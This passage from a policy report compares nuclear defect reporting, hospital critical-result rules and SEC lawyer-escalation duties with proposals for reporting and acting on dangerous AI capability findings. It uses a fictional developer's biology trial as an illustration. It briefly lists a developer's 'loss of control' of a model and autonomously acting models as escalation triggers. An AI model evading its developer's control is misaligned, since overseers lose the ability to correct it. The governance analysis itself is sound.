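| The company tells a director or responsible officer about a confirmed defect | Five working days after the evaluation |
| That person notifies the NRC | Two days after learning of the defect, and in writing within 30 days |

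The written report must describe the corrective action, name whoever is responsible for it and give the time it will take. An officer can authorise a colleague to send the notice but remains responsible for it. Officers who "knowingly and consciously" fail to give notice can personally face a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes.

The interim report is the feature of Part 21 that AI rules most need. Part 21 defines "discovery" as the completion of the first document that identifies the fault, so a company can't postpone the deadline by arguing about what the fault means. If the company is still unsure after 60 days, it must tell the regulator in an interim report. Under a similar rule, Northmere, the fictional developer that ordered a three-month trial, would have had to report its biology result in early February, while the trial was still running. Sixty days is too long for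 AI, since OpenAI took only 25 to go from its first warning about Astra to a firm conclusion, but a two-week limit could work the same way.

The comparison fails on the definition of a fault. An engineer can measure a valve against its specification, but Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons contains no score to measure a model against. The right remedy is also less clear. A supplier can usually repair or replace a bad valve, while a developer might respond to a dangerous capability with better filters, tighter security, more training or a delay, and experts may disagree about which is enough. The NRC also licenses reactors and can order one to shut down, but no American agency has that power over an AI model.

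### Critical results in hospitals

When a blood test shows a potassium level that could stop a patient's heart, federal rules require the laboratory to immediately alert the person who ordered the test or whoever is responsible for using the result. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has long required them to define which results are critical, who must report those results to whom, and how quickly. Hospitals must also measure whether staff report on time.

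Delivering a test result doesn't guarantee follow-up. In a 2009 study, Hardeep Singh and colleagues tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at an American veterans' hospital. Clinicians had not opened 18% of the alerts after two weeks. After four weeks, nearly 8% of the alerts had led to no follow-up, with little difference between opened alerts (7.3%) and unopened ones (9.7%). The odds of a missed follow-up roughly doubled when the system alerted two clinicians instead of one.

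The study covered one hospital, and patients with two clinicians may have had more complicated care. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of a rule that sends a capability finding to the board, an evaluator and three agencies, since each might expect another to act. Such a rule should make one person responsible for the response and require a record of when the message arrives and when that person decides.

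Medicine has two advantages that AI lacks. Doctors broadly agree on which potassium levels are dangerous and how to treat them. A hospital patient also has a doctor, while a developer has no comparable relationship with the people its model might harm.

### Lawyers who must keep asking

The SEC (2012) sets rules in Part 205 of its regulations for lawyers who advise companies on securities law. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation must report it promptly to the company's chief legal officer, who must make suitable inquiries. An officer who finds no violation must explain why to the lawyer. Otherwise, the officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly and must tell the lawyer about the response. The wording on the officer's duty was the same in May 2025, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes regulations.

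If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must take the evidence to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Lawyers who are still dissatisfied must explain why to the officers and directors they told. They may report some violations to the SEC but don't have to. The SEC can censure lawyers who break these rules or bar them from practising before it.

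A response can be appropriate even if the company changes nothing. The lawyer must reasonably believe that there is no violation, that the company has dealt with the violation, or that another lawyer has reviewed the evidence with the directors' consent. In the last case, the company must also have substantially carried out any recommendations, or have a defence it can properly argue.

Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to take "unresolved" concerns to the board, but leave others to define the word. Part 205 suggests a useful definition. A concern remains unresolved until the person who raised it has an answer that a competent colleague could accept, so ignoring a concern doesn't resolve it. Under such a rule, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have to give a worried evaluator a reasoned answer, and the evaluator would have to go to independent directors if no adequate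 answer came.

Anthropic's securities lawyers already have these duties, because Part 205 covers companies that have filed to go public. But a dangerous test result is not by itself a violation of law. Evaluators also have no professional licence to lose if they stay quiet. Two competent biologists can disagree about whether a filter is good enough. "Reasonable time" would also be a poor deadline for AI, because a company could release a new model before anyone agreed that the time had run out.

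### A coordinator and its "defenders"

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues published the most detailed plan for AI, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, in June 2024. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. Dual-use capabilities could cause serious harm but may also help people defend against it.

Under the plan, anyone who finds such a capability, whether a developer, an evaluator or an independent researcher, would report it to a federal coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. Each type of risk would have a working group with a lead agency. The tentative leads are the health department for biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear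 and radiological weapons, and the cybersecurity agency CISA for hacking and deception. No existing agency is clearly suited to handle models that act autonomously, so the coordinator would handle those itself. A threat of hundreds of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council.

The office would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. O'Brien and colleagues considered placing it in the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the federal AI testing centre, CISA or an Energy Department office.

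They illustrate the plan with an invented case. Academic testers discover that an unreleased biology tool can design viable viruses, some of which would get past the screening at DNA synthesis companies. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If it doesn't, the testers can do so themselves. The lead agency confirms the result in a secure laboratory and may ask the developer to restrict access to the tool. Agencies and DNA companies then develop better screening, and government scientists explore using the tool to design vaccines. Forecasts in the scenario suggest they have six to 12 months before many others can build a similar tool.

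This would fix one of the worst gaps in the American arrangements, because the testing centre would have somewhere to send a biology result. But the plan calls for deadlines only for developers, not for the agencies, so a lead agency could receive an alarming report and take months to decide what to do. Requiring a named official to reply in writing within ten working days would be a small addition.

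### What has been built since 2024

The plan assumed that the government could build on Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that even that order never required companies to run specific evaluations.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, and calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The clearinghouse sounds similar to the coordinator, but it is for finding and fixing software flaws (ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026), so a biology result would not belong there. The order also disclaims any authority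 to require licences or advance clearance for models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

The testing centre has meanwhile become less independent. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

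| What the plan recommends | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress creates a coordinator and strengthens reporting duties | Not done; the clearinghouse handles software flaws |
| The president or Congress names lead agencies | No published assignments |
| Congress funds the testing centre to take part in evaluations | The centre tests models by agreement but has no permanent leader |
| NIST or another body develops a common language for reporting and sorting capabilities | October's federal practices define incidents, not capabilities |
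| Developers accept capability reports from independent researchers | The federal practices recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems |
| Developers write response plans and build relationships with agencies | Partly done, through safety frameworks and voluntary contacts |
| Developers and working groups look for defensive uses | No working groups, though Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that fix software |

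The FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, was still awaiting committee consideration in August, when one of its supporters wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In October, a senator from each party urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Their letter called for more rigorous federal testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A new House caucus with 26 founding members plans bipartisan bills on safety and on responding to security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

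The December encryption findings are probably the real case closest to the plan. The reports reached the right agencies without a coordinator because the companies already knew whom to call.

### Report early, stop later

If developers must report a capability only when it is dangerous enough to require stopping work, officials first hear about it when they should already be acting. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a "significant buffer" between the reporting threshold and the higher threshold for stopping work. The proposal is for a hypothetical government-run AI project, but the reasoning also applies to private developers, because reporting is far less of a burden than stopping work.

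Northmere's trial shows how the two thresholds could work. It recorded seven successes with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The result may be too uncertain to justify halting a project, but it is easily enough to justify a confidential report.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants reports at regular intervals and after each set increase in effective computing power, which includes gains from better methods. Urgent findings would go through a faster channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send the president critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

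Early reports also leave more remedies available. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, it may be unable to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running one takes only a few, so preventing the training is much easier than controlling every copy afterwards. This argument is strongest for extreme capabilities and weaker for a borderline result like Northmere's.

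### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, which is Anthropic's main reason for refusing to promise a unilateral pause. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a dangerous capability test should pause some of its work and notify other developers, which would then pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the capability and adding adequate safeguards. Developers could do this voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor or because a law requires it.

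A law would be the firmest basis for a duty to act, because a company under commercial pressure can leave a voluntary scheme. Competition law is also an obstacle to private agreements. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government clarify what companies may share, as it did for cyber threats in 2014, but they acknowledge that information about capabilities is more commercially sensitive. News of a dangerous capability could also encourage a careless rival to pursue it.

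The reported pause in cryptography research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google suggests that AI companies can coordinate when the government asks them to. But that pause covered one narrow field, and pausing most frontier training would require them to give up far more.

### When to involve other countries

Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose a test with eight criteria:

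1. AI helped cause the incident.
2. The incident is within the scheme's scope, which leaves out military uses, for example.
3. Certain events trigger escalation immediately, before anyone confirms harm. They include AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control.
4. Assessors decide whether to treat the incident alone or as part of a pattern.
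5. They rate the harm on a five-level scale.
6. If the harm falls below the severity threshold, they ask whether containing it requires cross-border coordination.
7. They also consider whether any irreversible harm has consequences abroad.
8. A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries.

The immediate triggers are the best part, because a developer that discovers its weights were stolen may never see what the thieves do with them. Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and identified three kinds of rule likely to miss incidents: those that apply only after harm is confirmed, those that cover only single events when the harm comes from many, and those that use legal tests that are hard to apply quickly.

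The criteria still start from an incident, so Northmere's trial might not qualify even though it suggests that the model could help with a weapon. Adding credible test results to the immediate triggers would solve that. Governments would also have to agree on who receives the alert and what that person must do.

### False alarms and hazardous details

A low reporting threshold will produce false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues' highest estimate is 1,000 reports a year, or little more than one a week for each of the 15 staff, which seems manageable. But the estimate assumes that most reports come from five to ten leading companies, and many weak reports from the public could overwhelm the office. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving priority to reports from known developers and evaluators. False alarms would do much more harm if every report automatically stopped a model, which is another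 reason to keep the two thresholds separate.

A central office would also be an attractive target for spies. The plan would keep model architecture, training data and training techniques out of the reports, and the coordinator would collect only what it needs. The first report could also leave out the steps for making a pathogen. The plan's provisional biology group has a dozen members. Sending all of them the full details at once would increase the risk of a leak, and the hospital study suggests it might also make each member less likely to act. The lead agency should get the report first and decide who else needs the details.

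Some findings are hard to report because producing or checking them may be illegal. If a model infers classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it risks prosecution, and checking whether a recipe for a controlled substance works could be a crime. A coordinator would need clear legal protections for people who report such results in good faith.

### Testing less to avoid findings

A rule that applies only when a company finds a danger gives the company a reason not to look for one. Sellers of older American homes must disclose any lead paint they know about but don't have to test for it, so a seller who would rather not know can skip the test. A developer could likewise skip biology evaluations if it had an expensive duty to act on the findings.

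Mandatory tests at fixed points would remove the simplest way to avoid a finding, which is not to test. A company would have to test before large-scale internal use, after each set increase in computing power, and every few months. It would have to report even reassuring results, so an official could notice a missing test.

Poor tests are a harder problem, and probably the strongest objection to a duty to act. A company could give novices too little time, use a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, or recruit too few people for a conclusive result. Outside evaluators could repeat some tests and regulators could inspect the methods, but both would need specialists, who are in short supply. Companies can already choose weak tests without such a duty, so testing and responses should be regulated together.

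### Undefined terms and missed deadlines

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposal's provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. Khan warns that definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. O'Brien and colleagues add that vague definitions can lead companies to report too much if they fear liability, or too little if they are unsure that the law will protect them.

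A law could avoid this problem by basing the trigger on a test threshold set in advance, like the 0.80 that Anthropic chose for its virology tasks. It could require the company to file its thresholds with a regulator and report any score above them within five days, so no one would first have to agree on what "severe" means. This would bring AI closer to the nuclear rule, with the threshold as the specification. Companies might set their thresholds too high, so the regulator would need the power to reject them.

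OpenAI's proposal also shows why a deadline needs a sensible default for when it is missed. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them. If it ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this would make the requirement weakest when the centre was busiest. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, a power similar to the one British MPs want.

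Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the centre misses its deadline. Two weeks would be reasonable for most models, and the centre's director should have to explain the delay to the developer in writing.
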